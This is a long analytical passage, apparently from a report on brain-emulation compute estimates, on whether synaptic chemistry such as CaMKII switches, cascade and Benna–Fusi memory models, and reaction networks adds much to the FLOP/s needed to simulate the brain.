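Chemical reactions inside a synapse determine which events change its weight, by how much and for how long, so not every arriving spike changes it. Upinder Bhalla, a neuroscientist in Bangalore who builds computer models of these reactions, therefore thinks that much of a neuron's information processing is chemical. In *Molecular computation in neurons*, Bhalla (2014) describes "an enormous and largely hidden layer of molecular computation" in addition to the adding up of electrical signals that neurons are usually described as doing. According to *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023), specialists no longer dispute that such mechanisms exist, and an adequate account of how brains compute has to include them.

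Hanson and others who regard most of the chemistry as upkeep can accept that some reactions carry information. They disagree with those who think the chemistry computes about how many reactions do this, and about whether a simulation has to model the reactions themselves.

### From calcium to receptors

The best-known example takes place on the receiving side of synapses that use the neurotransmitter glutamate, which binds there to two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open at once and produce most of the immediate electrical effect. NMDA receptors let in calcium, but only if glutamate has bound to them and the neuron's voltage has already risen, because at rest a magnesium ion blocks their channel.

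The calcium binds to calmodulin, a small protein with four binding sites. When calcium is scarce, the amount of calmodulin with all four sites filled rises roughly with the fourth power of the calcium concentration, so doubling the calcium can produce up to 16 times as much. Small leaks of calcium therefore have little effect compared with large bursts.

Loaded calmodulin activates CaMKII, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. Each CaMKII molecule usually has twelve similar subunits. If calmodulin activates two neighbouring subunits at the same time, one can attach a phosphate group to the other, which then stays partly active after the calcium has gone. A single brief pulse of calcium produces few such pairs, while a rapid series produces many. Active CaMKII raises the synaptic weight by increasing the current that AMPA receptors pass and helping to anchor more of them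 opposite the release site. A smaller but longer rise in calcium favours enzymes that remove phosphate groups, and the synapse loses receptors.

### Coincidences, switches and sequences

This pathway detects coincidences. Glutamate is present only if the sending neuron has just fired, and the voltage is high only if the receiving neuron is already active, so a lot of calcium enters when both are true. Carlsmith cites Bhalla's observation that one form of plasticity depends on differences of only a few milliseconds between spikes in the two neurons.

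A program can do the same job without simulating calcium, by recording when each neuron last fired and adjusting the weight according to the interval. Carlsmith tentatively estimates that this takes three to five FLOPs per update. Such a rule may not match the real synapse in every situation, but it shows that reproducing a reaction's effect can take much less computation than simulating the reaction itself.

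Chemistry can also act as a switch, if an active enzyme helps to activate more of the same enzyme. Bhalla and Ravi Iyengar found self-sustaining loops of this general kind in a 1999 model of signalling pathways. A simple equation, with numbers chosen for convenience, shows how they work. If *x* is the share of the enzyme that is active, then

rate of change of *x* = *x*² / (0.16 + *x*²) − *x*

The first term stands for activation by enzyme that is already active, and the second for enzyme switching off. The two balance when *x* is 0, 0.2 or 0.8. If a burst of calcium pushes *x* above 0.2, *x* climbs to 0.8 and stays there after the calcium has gone. If the burst is too weak, *x* falls back to 0. The cell can replace every molecule of the enzyme, a few at a time, without losing the setting. Bhalla argues that chains of molecular switches could keep a cell's memory stable in this way despite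 random reactions, but whether brains store long-term memories this way is a separate question.

Measuring *x* would reveal something about the synapse's past, so the enzyme carries information, but that does not mean a model must simulate the enzyme. Computing *x* directly takes about six FLOPs per time step, with perhaps a thousand steps a second. If only the switch's on-or-off state matters later, a program can store one bit and change it when the input is strong enough. The program needs that bit because the switch is an internal variable. A model that left out the enzyme as upkeep would get the synapse's later behaviour wrong. One bit may be too little if *x* is often near the threshold or if several switches compete for the same enzyme.

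Reactions might even distinguish the order in which inputs arrive. Bhalla (2017), in *Synaptic input sequence discrimination on behavioral timescales mediated by reaction-diffusion chemistry*, modelled synapses spaced along a dendrite. An input at one synapse starts a reaction whose products diffuse along the dendrite and set off more of the same reaction, which creates a slow chemical wave. An input that arrives at another synapse together with the wave makes the wave stronger. Suppose that five synapses are 2 micrometres apart and the wave moves at 2 micrometres per second. If the synapses receive inputs in order, one second apart, each input meets the wave and adds to it. In a scrambled order most inputs miss the wave and the response stays weak. (The reverse order would work too if the dendrite were uniform, because the wave can travel in either direction.)

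Bhalla's models predict that the stretches of dendrite that respond to sequences are 5 to 30 micrometres long and detect intervals of 0.2 to 5 seconds. A single spike lasts about a millisecond, while many things an animal needs to recognise, such as a series of places along a path, take seconds. Chemistry could therefore cover timescales that fast electrical signals don't. In the models, the reactions could also modify nearby ion channels and so change when the neuron fires, which is all the signalling bottleneck requires.

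This is a prediction from simulations, and networks of ordinary model neurons can also learn to recognise sequences. Bhalla first obtained the effect in abstract models of the signalling, then in models with realistic neuron shapes, electrical properties and chemistry based on data from rats. Since the abstract models could tell sequences apart, that ability does not depend on including every reaction. Reproducing exactly which sequences a particular rat's neuron responds to might require more detail.

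### Thagard's protein count

Thagard, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo, made a broader case that covers the whole brain in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002). He begins with cells in general. A typical human cell contains about a billion protein molecules of some 10,000 kinds. Receptors detect chemical signals from outside, enzymes pass them on and can amplify them hundreds of times at each stage, and the cell releases signals in response. Thagard thinks this is literally computing. He cites Marcelo Magnasco's 1997 proof that chemical reactions can carry out the operations of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a 1994 experiment in which Leonard Adleman solved a hard combinatorial problem with strands of DNA.

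These results show what chemistry can do in principle, but they apply to a liver as much as to a brain. Thagard does not think that livers have minds, so he also gives reasons specific to neurons. One is that the effects of some signalling molecules last for hours or days. Another is that chemicals connect neurons that share no synapse. Hormones can carry a signal from cells metres away, and the gas nitric oxide diffuses from one neuron to others nearby. Whether a neuron fires therefore depends on more than its synaptic input.

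Thagard admits there is little direct evidence tying problem solving to particular chemicals, and he connects them through emotion. Drugs that alter neurotransmitters change people's moods, and mood affects how people categorise things, solve problems and make decisions. He also describes patients with damage to the links between the neocortex and the amygdala, which is important for emotion. These patients keep their verbal and mathematical abilities but make very poor decisions. Such cases are good evidence that emotion matters to thought, but they reveal little about chemistry because the damage was to connections between brain regions. The evidence from drugs is more relevant, and it supports including the chemicals that affect mood in a model of a human mind.

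Chemicals that spread widely also take fairly little computing power to include, because many cells share the same concentration. Tracking 100 chemicals in each of the brain's roughly one million cubic millimetres, with ten updates a second and 10 FLOPs per update, would take about 1e10 FLOP/s. Calculating their effects on neurons would take more. If each of 1e11 neurons responded to ten of these chemicals, with the same update rate and FLOPs per update, the total would be about 1e14 FLOP/s, which is still well within Carlsmith's range. Nitric oxide and other signals that vary over shorter distances would need a finer grid.

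Thagard's own estimate is much higher. He was responding to Kurzweil, who had multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations per second to get 2e16 calculations per second. Thagard counts proteins instead of neurons and writes that "a billion times 100 billion" is 1e17, but the correct product is 1e20. He then multiplies by a million, on the guess that a neuron which releases hormones might influence a million others, and reaches 1e23 calculations per second. Correcting the first multiplication would give 1e26. The figure of 1e21 in Carlsmith's review matches neither total.

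Thagard's calculation has bigger problems than the missing factor of a thousand. It includes a number of proteins and a number of affected neurons but no rate at which the proteins act, whereas Kurzweil's included a rate of 200 per second. It also assumes that every protein can influence a million neurons, although many proteins are structural and most of the others act only inside their own cell. The corrected figure happens to equal Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating the proteome, but they calculated theirs differently.

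Thagard doubts whether each protein should count as a processor, and he uses the number mainly to show that Kurzweil's might be far too low. He also doesn't think that all models of the mind have to be molecular. He compares models to maps. A map of the world is enough to show that Italy is south of Switzerland, but hikers in the Alps need more detail.

### Why a chemical computation is not a FLOP

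Bhalla thinks chemical computing is extensive, but his figure is much lower than Thagard's. According to Carlsmith, Bhalla's 2014 paper suggests that each neuron performs about 1e6 chemical computations per second. For a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, that is 100 to 1,000 computations per second for each synapse. The brain's 1e11 neurons would together perform 1e17 per second, a billionth of Thagard's corrected total. If each took one FLOP to simulate, the brain's chemistry would need 1e17 FLOP/s, which is the top of Carlsmith's range.

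But there is no reason to expect that simulating one chemical computation takes one FLOP. A chemical computation is less precisely defined than a FLOP, and the number of them depends on what one counts. If an enzyme's response to a burst of calcium counts as one, for example, simulating it step by step might take thousands of FLOPs, while a rule that predicts the outcome might take only a few.

Consider a reaction in which molecules A and B join to form C, and C can split again. In a short time Δ*t*, the amount of C changes by

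(*k*₁ × A × B − *k*₂ × C) × Δ*t*

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that set the speed of each direction. The formula takes five operations, and updating the amounts of A, B and C takes three more. At a thousand steps per second, this one reaction needs 8,000 FLOP/s even if almost nothing is happening. Shorter steps give more accurate results and cost more. Bhalla, in *Discussion on models*, reports the same trade-off for his own simulations, which use a slightly more elaborate formula.

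Real pathways contain many reactions. Rasumov and De Schutter (2015) began their study of the energy used by chemical computing, *ATP consumption in molecular signaling of CA1 Hippocampus neurons*, with 2,000 reactions from the signalling pathways of one type of neuron in the hippocampus. At 8,000 FLOP/s per reaction, simulating all 2,000 takes 1.6e7 FLOP/s. The table shows how many FLOP/s a whole brain would need if every neuron or synapse ran the full set.

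| Where the simulation runs the reactions | Updates per second | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| One set per neuron | 1,000 | 1.6e18 |
| One set per synapse | 1,000 | 1.6e21 to 1.6e22 |
| One set per synapse | 1 | 1.6e18 to 1.6e19 |

These are rough figures, and a real synapse may not contain all 2,000 reactions. But they show that the computing power needed depends heavily on choices other than whether the chemistry computes. The last row may be closer to what many reactions need, since Bhalla describes several types of chemical computing within synapses as taking seconds. The fast steps after calcium arrives would need more frequent updates. Viswan and Bhalla (2023), in *Understanding molecular signaling cascades in neural disease using multi-resolution models*, describe signalling events lasting from milliseconds to potentially a lifetime. Updating all of these as often as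 the fastest ones need would waste most of the computation.

Rasumov and De Schutter also analysed more than 60 million possible feedback loops among the reactions. These loops are different paths through the same set of reactions, so a simulation that calculates the 2,000 reaction rates includes the effects of all the loops without extra computation. The number of loops is a better guide to how hard the system is to understand than to how much computing power is needed to simulate it.

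### Assuming complexity by default

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019*, De Schutter says that neuroscientists can't yet put any limit on the biological detail that might matter for matching the brain's abilities. In his view, many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis, and better imaging keeps revealing unknown complexity. For example, only about 20 per cent of spikes cause a synapse to release neurotransmitter. Drawing random numbers from a simple distribution might be enough to reproduce this, but the brain might also control the randomness in more complicated ways, and he calls it "a dangerous game" to simplify such things before understanding them.

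De Schutter also explains why evolution would produce so much complexity. If every protein had a unique function, a single bad mutation could stop the whole system. When functions overlap, other proteins can take over and performance suffers only a little. This overlap is a good reason to distrust papers that assign one function to one protein, but a weaker reason to simulate every protein, because a model might be able to combine several that do similar work. De Schutter himself accepts some simplification, since he thinks a model of synaptic transmission probably doesn't need to follow individual neurotransmitter molecules as they diffuse across the gap.

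Stephen Larson goes further. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, he thinks that compute estimates should use the worst case by default, including all the information processing in cell biology, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to simplify. Larson co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. He suspects that neuroscientists give spikes too much importance because they are easy to measure. He also points to slower processes that simple models leave out. For example, cells may store memory in their combinations of proteins, and gene expression can be seen as a type of computation.

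Larson and Meister respond to the same lack of evidence with opposite defaults. The drawback of Larson's default is that the worst case has no obvious limit. Taken literally, it leads to the last row of Sandberg and Bostrom's table, at 1e43 FLOP/s. OpenWorm works at a less detailed level, with neuron models roughly as detailed as the Hodgkin–Huxley model, plus some additions. The team plans to get the worm's behaviour right first and then see what it can remove. Larson also grants that the worm's neurons may do little computing that matters to its behaviour.

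The best default depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Someone buying a computer to emulate a brain has reason to plan for the worst case, because a machine that is too small would be useless. Someone asking how soon computers could match human abilities might wrongly rule out an early date by using the same worst-case estimate. Larson concludes overall that the evidence is insufficient to support any estimate. That is a reason to consider a wide range of figures, including low ones, rather than adopt the highest.

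### Processes that exploit their medium

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019*, Cao gives a more specific reason to expect that the details matter. She says that the brain uses its biochemistry to compute efficiently, whereas a digital computer shields its functions from the physical details of its hardware. Proteins interact whether or not anyone calculates the result, so these interactions are "free" for the brain. A computer has to calculate them, which can take a lot of computing power.

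She gives the bacterium *E. coli* as a warning. Despite great effort and a lot of computing power, nobody had managed to capture the behaviour of this single cell in a computational model. Artificial cells had also proved very difficult to build, even though biologists basically know the components, because the reactions have to be in a delicate balance. Both examples are evidence that the right model is hard to find, but weaker evidence about the computing power needed to run it, since a model with the wrong reaction speeds will fail on any computer. Cao makes a similar distinction when she says that a model containing only the dynamics that matter for some set of tasks might need little computing power, but that there is no principled procedure for identifying those dynamics.

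Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, builds on a 2022 paper in which Cao describes the range of molecular interactions that affect cognition. Each neuron has a set of chemical sensors, and there seems to be no efficient way to reproduce what these do except with the original chemistry. If so, a neuron's functional role depends on fine details of what it is made of. This is a serious difficulty for replacing one neuron in a living brain with an electronic device, because the device would have to detect and release real molecules. It is less serious for a simulation of the whole brain, where the neighbouring neurons are simulated too. Dopamine can then be a number that one part of the program passes to another. The simulation still has to get dopamine's effects right, but it doesn't need anything shaped like a dopamine molecule.

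Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), grants that a computer might be able to carry out the brain's processes in principle, and asks whether this is feasible in practice. She calls a system practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

1. A formal description of the system exists that people could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material.
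2. The description is rich enough to account for all the system's known functional capacities.

Chirimuuta thinks brains fail this test. Current artificial neural networks meet the first condition but not the second, because they leave out the chemistry. A description that included all the molecular signalling might meet the second, but she expects running it to take far too much computing power.

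Chirimuuta's main argument is about efficiency. A person signaling with a forearm could use two positions, up and down, to send one bit at a time. Using the arm's exact angle would send more, but that code relies on a particular property of arms and is harder to transfer to another object. Brains evolved under tight limits on energy and materials, so Chirimuuta expects them to use as many properties of their cells as they can. If the fine details made no difference to information processing, she argues, the brain would be wasting most of its capacity, and evolution "could not afford to be so wasteful".

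The forearm example doesn't support the conclusion about computing power. If an observer can distinguish 32 angles, the arm's position carries five bits, and a computer can represent it with one small number without simulating the muscles and bones. So a system can save a lot of energy by making full use of a physical property and still take very little computation to simulate.

Evolution may also leave a property unused because the burden of controlling it would outweigh the benefit. Chirimuuta accepts that noise and unwanted side reactions limit how much a cell can exploit, and that biological systems need not be optimal. Hanson reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that natural selection would shield the brain's signals from everything else. Both pressures are real, and only experiments can show which has influenced a particular reaction more. Chirimuuta calls the amount of detail needed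 an open question in neuroscience, and notes that one extremely simplified model of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

She concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. By "human-like" she means a system that achieves all human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating what the brain does. That definition is much closer to emulating a brain than to the task-performance standard. She allows that artificial neural networks may already have, or may someday have, an alien kind of intelligence.

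Chirimuuta suggests that researchers estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the chemical as well as the electrical processing in a neural circuit. She does not give an estimate herself, and without one it is unclear whether the amount is prohibitive. The rough figures for 2,000 reactions suggest that the answer could vary widely. Carlsmith puts the speed of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, at 4e17 FLOP/s. If memory and communication were no obstacle, running one set of reactions per neuron would take four such machines, while running a set at every synapse a thousand times a second could take 40,000.

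## The view that synaptic chemistry matters but is cheap to summarise

On this view, synaptic chemistry is essential to learning, but a simulation needs to include very little of it. The simulation only has to reproduce how the reactions change a synapse's weight over minutes or years, and a handful of internal variables per synapse may be enough for that. The main support comes from mathematical models of memory, which give good reasons to think that a synapse needs more than one variable and some reason to think that it doesn't need many more.

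### Why one number per synapse is not enough

Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, explain what goes wrong if a synapse has only two possible weights, weak and strong, and nothing else. Suppose that an experience leaves its mark on *N* such synapses by strengthening some and weakening others. Later experiences keep overwriting them. If events that could change a synapse arrive at rate *r*, and each has probability *q* of actually changing it, the share of synapses still untouched after time *t* is e^(−*qrt*). The original experience also changed only a fraction *q* of the synapses, so the remaining trace of it is

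signal ≈ *qN* × e^(−*qrt*)

Other memories stored in the same synapses create random fluctuations of about √*N*, which are the noise. The memory becomes undetectable when the signal falls to the level of the noise, and this happens after

lifetime ≈ ln(*q*√*N*) / (*qr*)

Memory lifetime grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses, so extra synapses hardly help. Fusi and colleagues estimated that two neurons firing at random twice a second would produce a possible plasticity event about every five seconds. If every event changes the synapse, a million synapses hold a memory for about 30 seconds and a billion hold it for about a minute. Real neurons probably fire less often, and halving the firing rate would make chance pairings of spikes a quarter as common, so memories would last four times as long. A thousandfold increase in synapses would still not double the lifetime.

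Making synapses harder to change lengthens a memory's lifetime but weakens its initial signal. At the best value of *q*, the lifetime grows with √*N* and reaches about 16 hours for a billion synapses. But each experience changes so few synapses that the signal starts at only 2.7 times the noise, however many synapses there are. That does not fit the common experience of remembering an ordinary event vividly at first and less well later. Adding more levels between weak and strong can also lengthen the lifetime, but only if strengthening and weakening balance very precisely, and the lifetime still grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

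Older network models seemed to store a number of memories proportional to the number of synapses. This was because their weights could grow without limit, which is impossible in a physical synapse.

### The cascade model and the limits on any synapse

Fusi and colleagues' solution, the cascade model, keeps the two weights but gives the synapse several hidden states at each. A strong synapse in its top state easily becomes weak. Further strengthening events may move it to a lower state, where it is about half as likely to become weak, and then to a lower one still. When the synapse does switch, it enters the top state of the other weight.

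At any time, some synapses in the population change easily and pick up new memories, while others resist change and hold old ones. As a result, the signal fades as a power of time instead of exponentially. If it fades as 1/*t*^*k*, it reaches the noise after a time that grows as

lifetime ∝ *N*^(1/(2*k*))

In the cascade model, *k* is about 1, so a memory's lifetime grows roughly with √*N*. Its initial strength does too, which removes the trade-off between the two.

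In 2013 Lahiri and Ganguli, in *A memory frontier for complex synapses*, looked for limits that hold for every synapse of this general kind. They allowed it two weights, *M* internal states and any set of probabilities for moving between the states. They proved that the signal can never start at more than √*N* times the noise, and that

lifetime ≤ √*N* × (*M* − 1) / (e*r*)

where e is about 2.7. A longer memory therefore requires more internal states. For a billion synapses to keep a memory detectable for 50 years, with a possible plasticity event every five seconds, each synapse would need at least 27,000 states. That may sound like a great deal of chemistry, but 15 on-off switches have 32,768 combinations. The designs that come closest to the limit barely register new memories, so a useful synapse would need more states than this minimum.

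### A chain of coupled variables

In *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015, final version 2016), Benna and Fusi found a design that keeps memories much longer than the cascade does. Each synapse has a chain of variables, which they compare to beakers of liquid connected by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synaptic weight. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to this beaker, and weakening it removes liquid. The levels in the other beakers are internal variables, which Benna and Fusi interpret as biochemical processes. Liquid flows along the chain in both directions, so a change in the weight gradually spreads to the slower variables, and these later pull the weight back towards its older values.

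If *u*ₖ is the level in beaker *k*, *C*ₖ is the area of its base and *g*ₖ is the width of the tube to the next beaker, then

*C*ₖ × rate of change of *u*ₖ = *g*ₖ₋₁ × (*u*ₖ₋₁ − *u*ₖ) + *g*ₖ × (*u*ₖ₊₁ − *u*ₖ)

The first beaker receives the plasticity events instead of a flow from the left, and the last one leaks into a reservoir whose level stays at zero. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube is half as wide, so the timescale *C*ₖ/*g*ₖ quadruples with each step along the chain.

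These sizes make a memory fade as 1/√*t*. A weight is the sum of past changes, each reduced according to its age. If the changes are random, the spread of the weight depends on the sum of the squares of the reduced changes. If memories faded more slowly than 1/√*t*, that sum would grow too fast for the weight to stay within any reasonable limit. A chain of identical beakers also gives this rate of fading, but it needs far too many of them. Merging them into progressively larger beakers reduces the number but speeds up the fading to 1/*t*, and narrowing the tubes slows it back to 1/√*t*.

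When *k* is one half, the lifetime grows almost in proportion to *N*. Benna and Fusi calculate that for the brain's 1e14 synapses, this could extend memory capacity by a factor of almost 1e7 over earlier models. The number of variables grows only with the logarithm of the lifetime. For illustration, Benna and Fusi assume one new memory a minute. At that rate, the slowest timescale of a ten-variable chain is about four years, and adding two more variables extends it to 64 years.

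| Synapse | Initial strength of a memory grows as | Lifetime grows as |
|---|---|---|
| One two-level weight, easily changed | √*N* | log *N* |
| One two-level weight, rarely changed | does not grow | √*N* |
| Cascade of hidden states | about √*N* | about √*N* |
| Upper limits for any synapse with two weights and *M* states | √*N* | √*N* × *M* |
| Chain of coupled variables | about √*N* | about *N* |

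The last row is consistent with the limits above it because a few variables have a huge number of joint states. Ten variables with 40 levels each have about 1e16 joint states.

The variables do not have to be precise, either. In Benna and Fusi's simulations, a few dozen levels were enough for the fastest variable and two for the slowest, so a chemical switch could serve as the slowest one. They also showed that the chain can branch and rejoin into a complicated network of beakers without changing how the first beaker behaves. This is probably the best theoretical argument that synaptic chemistry can be summarised with little computing power. A complicated set of reactions can have the same effect on the weight as a short chain, so a program that needs only the weight can run the chain instead.

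However, the variables must interact. According to *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021), if they fade at the right combination of speeds but do not interact, the lifetime falls back to √*N* and new memories are weaker too.

The hidden levels also affect how a synapse behaves later. In one simulation, two synapses were strengthened, one 5 times and the other 50 times, and then weakened to nearly the same weight. The first stayed weak, while the second soon recovered. A copy of a particular brain would therefore need the hidden levels of its synapses as well as their weights.

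It is less clear how far these results apply to real synapses. The calculations assume that memories are random and unrelated to one another, and that an ideal observer can read every relevant weight. Benna and Fusi confirmed the predicted growth in two small simulated circuits, neither of which had the structure of a brain. Performance also drops sharply if strengthening and weakening are unbalanced, so real synapses would need a further process to keep them balanced.

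The variables don't have to be inside the synapse, either. Benna and Fusi suggest that the fast ones could belong to synapses in the hippocampus and the slow ones to synapses in the cortex, with replayed brain activity carrying information between them. Evidence from real synapses so far supports a shorter chain. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) cites models of experimental results that need at least three such variables.

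### The cost of ten variables

A program can simulate the chain in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the flow through each tube with a subtraction and a multiplication. It then subtracts each beaker's outflow from its inflow, scales the result by the beaker's size and adds it to the level. This takes about 5 FLOPs per variable per step, or 50 per step for a ten-variable chain.

Most of this work is unnecessary, because the tenth variable changes about 260,000 times more slowly than the first. Suppose that the program updates the first variable at every step, the second at every fourth step, the third at every sixteenth, and so on. The average number of updates per step is then

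1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... < 4/3

and it stays below 4/3 however long the chain is. The program also has to keep a running total of what flows towards each slow variable between its updates, which raises the cost of an update to about 6 FLOPs. The whole chain then takes about 8 FLOPs per step, compared with 6 for the fastest variable alone. (It still needs memory for all ten.)

The next table scales both methods up to a whole brain, assuming 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses.

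| When the program moves the chain forward | All ten variables at every step, FLOP/s | Slow variables less often, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| When a spike arrives | 5e14 to 5e16 | 8e13 to 8e15 |
| Every millisecond | 5e18 to 5e19 | 8e17 to 8e18 |

Updating slow variables less often reduces the computation about sixfold. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive reduces it far more, as it does when each synapse is modelled as a single weight. The computing power needed therefore depends more on the assumption that nothing important happens between spikes than on the number of variables.

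The theory measures time by the number of memories stored, so a program doesn't have to update a synapse between memories. *Efficient online learning with low-precision synaptic variables* (Benna and Fusi, 2017) describes versions of the synapse for computer chips that change only when a new memory arrives. In one version, each variable is a small counter, and the next slower variable changes only when that counter overflows. With random inputs this happens about one time in four, so slower variables are updated less often without a schedule. This design fits seven timescales into 21 bits, compared with 35 for the original model, and its memories fade at about the same rate. It also works better when successive changes are similar, as they often would be in real life.

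### A test in artificial networks

All of this theory is about storing random patterns, and the same design might not help a system that has to learn useful skills. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, tested the design in artificial neural networks, which tend to lose an old skill when they train on a new one. Their networks learned by trial and error to balance a pole on a moving cart and to catch falling fruit. The researchers switched between these two simple games every 20,000 rounds and measured how long a network took to regain its skill. Some networks had ordinary weights, while in others each parameter was the first variable in a chain of 30.

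The ordinary networks learned to balance the pole at the start, but after catching fruit for a while they relearned it with great difficulty or not at all. This happened at every learning rate the researchers tried. The networks with chains relearned it quickly every time. They were sometimes slower than the ordinary networks to learn the fruit game at first, but later they learned it faster too.

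In another experiment, networks learned a single game without the usual store of past experiences to practise on. The chain helped a lot in the pole game but not in the fruit game, where an ordinary network learned slightly faster. Kaplanis and colleagues ran each type of network only three times. In early trials on Atari video games, larger networks with chains had difficulty matching the performance of ordinary ones. The experiments therefore show that a chain can protect skills, not just random patterns, but only on small problems. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), a later review, still treats this kind of synaptic complexity as a promising way to learn new things without losing old ones.

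In the two-game experiment, the program with chains took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run as the ordinary one. But the computation for a chain rises in proportion to its length, and Kaplanis and colleagues saved time by replacing 64 small steps with one large one after each round, so this result doesn't show that 30 variables need little computation. The team also used more variables than it needed. The first variable had a timescale of about 600 updates, and if each later one is four times slower, nine would have covered the whole training run of about 34 million updates.

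### Carlsmith's budget for learning

Carlsmith concludes from this experiment that Benna and Fusi's model might take 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse, though he marks the estimate as very uncertain. He uses it as one guide to his learning budget of 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse. The lower part of that range covers simple rules based on spike timing, as well as the method that trains most artificial networks, which works out how each weight contributed to an error and adds about as much computation as running the network. The top of the range covers Benna and Fusi's model even if it takes 30 times as much computation, and leaves some margin.

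Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed favoured figures in this range, and others were open to much higher ones. Learning methods that also use the curvature of the error would take far more computation, but nobody had suggested to Carlsmith that the brain uses them. Energy use is weak evidence that learning takes little computation. More than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, and learning shares the rest with everything else the tissue does. Carlsmith gives this little weight, because a process can use hardly any energy and still take a lot of computation to simulate.

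He relies more on the slowness of learning. Adult mice lose and grow about 3 to 5 per cent of their dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, over two weeks. If people replaced 5 per cent of their synapses every two weeks, the brain would form 4 million to 40 million new ones a second. Even at a million FLOPs per new synapse, simulating this would take only 4e12 to 4e13 FLOP/s. Other parts of learning are slow too. Signals carried by chemicals diffusing through the cell can take seconds, and biologists call a gene's response "rapid" if it happens within minutes.

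Carlsmith himself points out the weakness in this argument, which is that a change may be rare even though the process that triggers it runs all the time. Suppose a synapse strengthens permanently only once a month, after its calcium level has followed a certain course for several seconds. A simulation would have to track the calcium all month to make the change at the right time.

The program can still skip the gaps between spikes if the calcium only decays, since a formula then gives its level when the next spike arrives. Benna and Fusi's chain allows the same shortcut, because its equations are linear as long as no variable reaches its limit. The program can rewrite the chain's ten levels as ten independent quantities that each shrink at a fixed rate, then update each in one step when the next spike arrives. At ten FLOPs per exponential, this takes between 100 and 200 FLOPs, however long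 the gap. That is slightly above Carlsmith's allowance but far less than running the chain continuously would take.

Reactions that feed back on themselves, such as an enzyme that activates more of itself, usually have no such formula. If a simulation has to follow them millisecond by millisecond, each FLOP per synapse per step adds 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith considers this the most obvious reason the estimate might be higher. He also accepts that some other model of learning might, like Benna and Fusi's, solve a problem that simple rules cannot, and that it might need more computation. But he does not think ignorance about how the brain learns is by itself a good reason to expect a large number.

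### One FLOP per synapse per second, or a thousand

Steven Byrnes disagrees on this point with David Dalrymple (davidad), a researcher whom Carlsmith also interviewed. Both start from about 1e14 synapses. Byrnes allows roughly 1 FLOP per synapse per second, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for the brain, while Dalrymple allows roughly 1,000, which gives 1e17 FLOP/s.

Davidad's figure is mainly for learning and memory, and he says it would be much lower for a brain that only used what it already knew. He imagines each small compartment of a neuron as a system of about ten variables that interact in "importantly nonlinear ways" and change about 100 times a second, which gives 1,000 variable updates a second. He mentions plasticity that depends on spike timing, which seems to have complex dynamics on a scale of 10 milliseconds, and chemical networks that may adjust properties of the compartment besides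 synaptic weights. He argues that slowness is no reason to leave such processes out of a model of learning, though people often dismiss them as too slow to affect a neuron's response to its present input.

Byrnes considers what algorithm the brain runs and how a programmer would write it. He doubts that the best program would contain a simulated neuron for every real one. In an example he calls a caricature, a stretch of dendrite responds only if ten neighbouring synapses all receive spikes at once. A program could check for this with simple logic, without doing arithmetic at each synapse or tracking any of the chemical reactions there.

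The number of internal variables explains little of the gap between Byrnes's and davidad's estimates. At Carlsmith's firing rates, a program that updated ten variables only when a spike arrived would make 1 to 10 updates per synapse per second. At one FLOP per update, as in davidad's calculation, this is at most ten times Byrnes's figure. The remaining factor of 100 or more comes from davidad's assumption that no simpler rule can replace the variables' interactions, so they need updating 100 times a second whether or not a spike has arrived.

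An intermediate answer is possible if the fast reactions settle within a tenth of a second after each spike. A simulation could then make ten rounds of updates and stop until the next spike. With ten variables, this takes 100 FLOPs per spike, or 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for 1e14 synapses. The true figure could also be higher than davidad's, because one FLOP is very little for a nonlinear update. The equation for a self-activating enzyme takes about six FLOPs, which would raise his total to 6e17 FLOP/s.

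Neither figure is based on a direct measurement. Researchers could test the assumption by sending many spike patterns through a synapse and checking whether a rule that uses only spike times and a few stored numbers predicts how the synapse's weight changes. If it does, a simulation needs to update the synapse only when a spike arrives.

Byrnes's approach suits the task-performance standard, while davidad's way of counting better suits copying a particular person. Even so, ten variables greatly simplify a synapse that has more than a thousand kinds of protein, and davidad's figure of 1e17 FLOP/s is a billionth of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for tracking the proteins.

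## How much synaptic detail the brain can use

Any simulation stores the state of each synapse with limited precision. The precision it needs depends on how small a difference between two synapses can change what the brain does. If tiny differences have no effect, rough values are enough, and the simulation can ignore any chemistry that only maintains the exact values.

### How precisely activity sets a synapse's size

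One axon sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes and connect to the same neuron, so if activity determines a synapse's strength, the two should end up equally strong. Any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) looked for such pairs in the rat hippocampus. They reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of tissue from electron microscope images of very thin slices, and measured the 287 dendritic spines wholly inside it. They used the volume of a spine's head as a measure of synaptic strength, because synapses on larger heads tend to have more receptors, more vesicles ready for release and a higher chance of releasing them.

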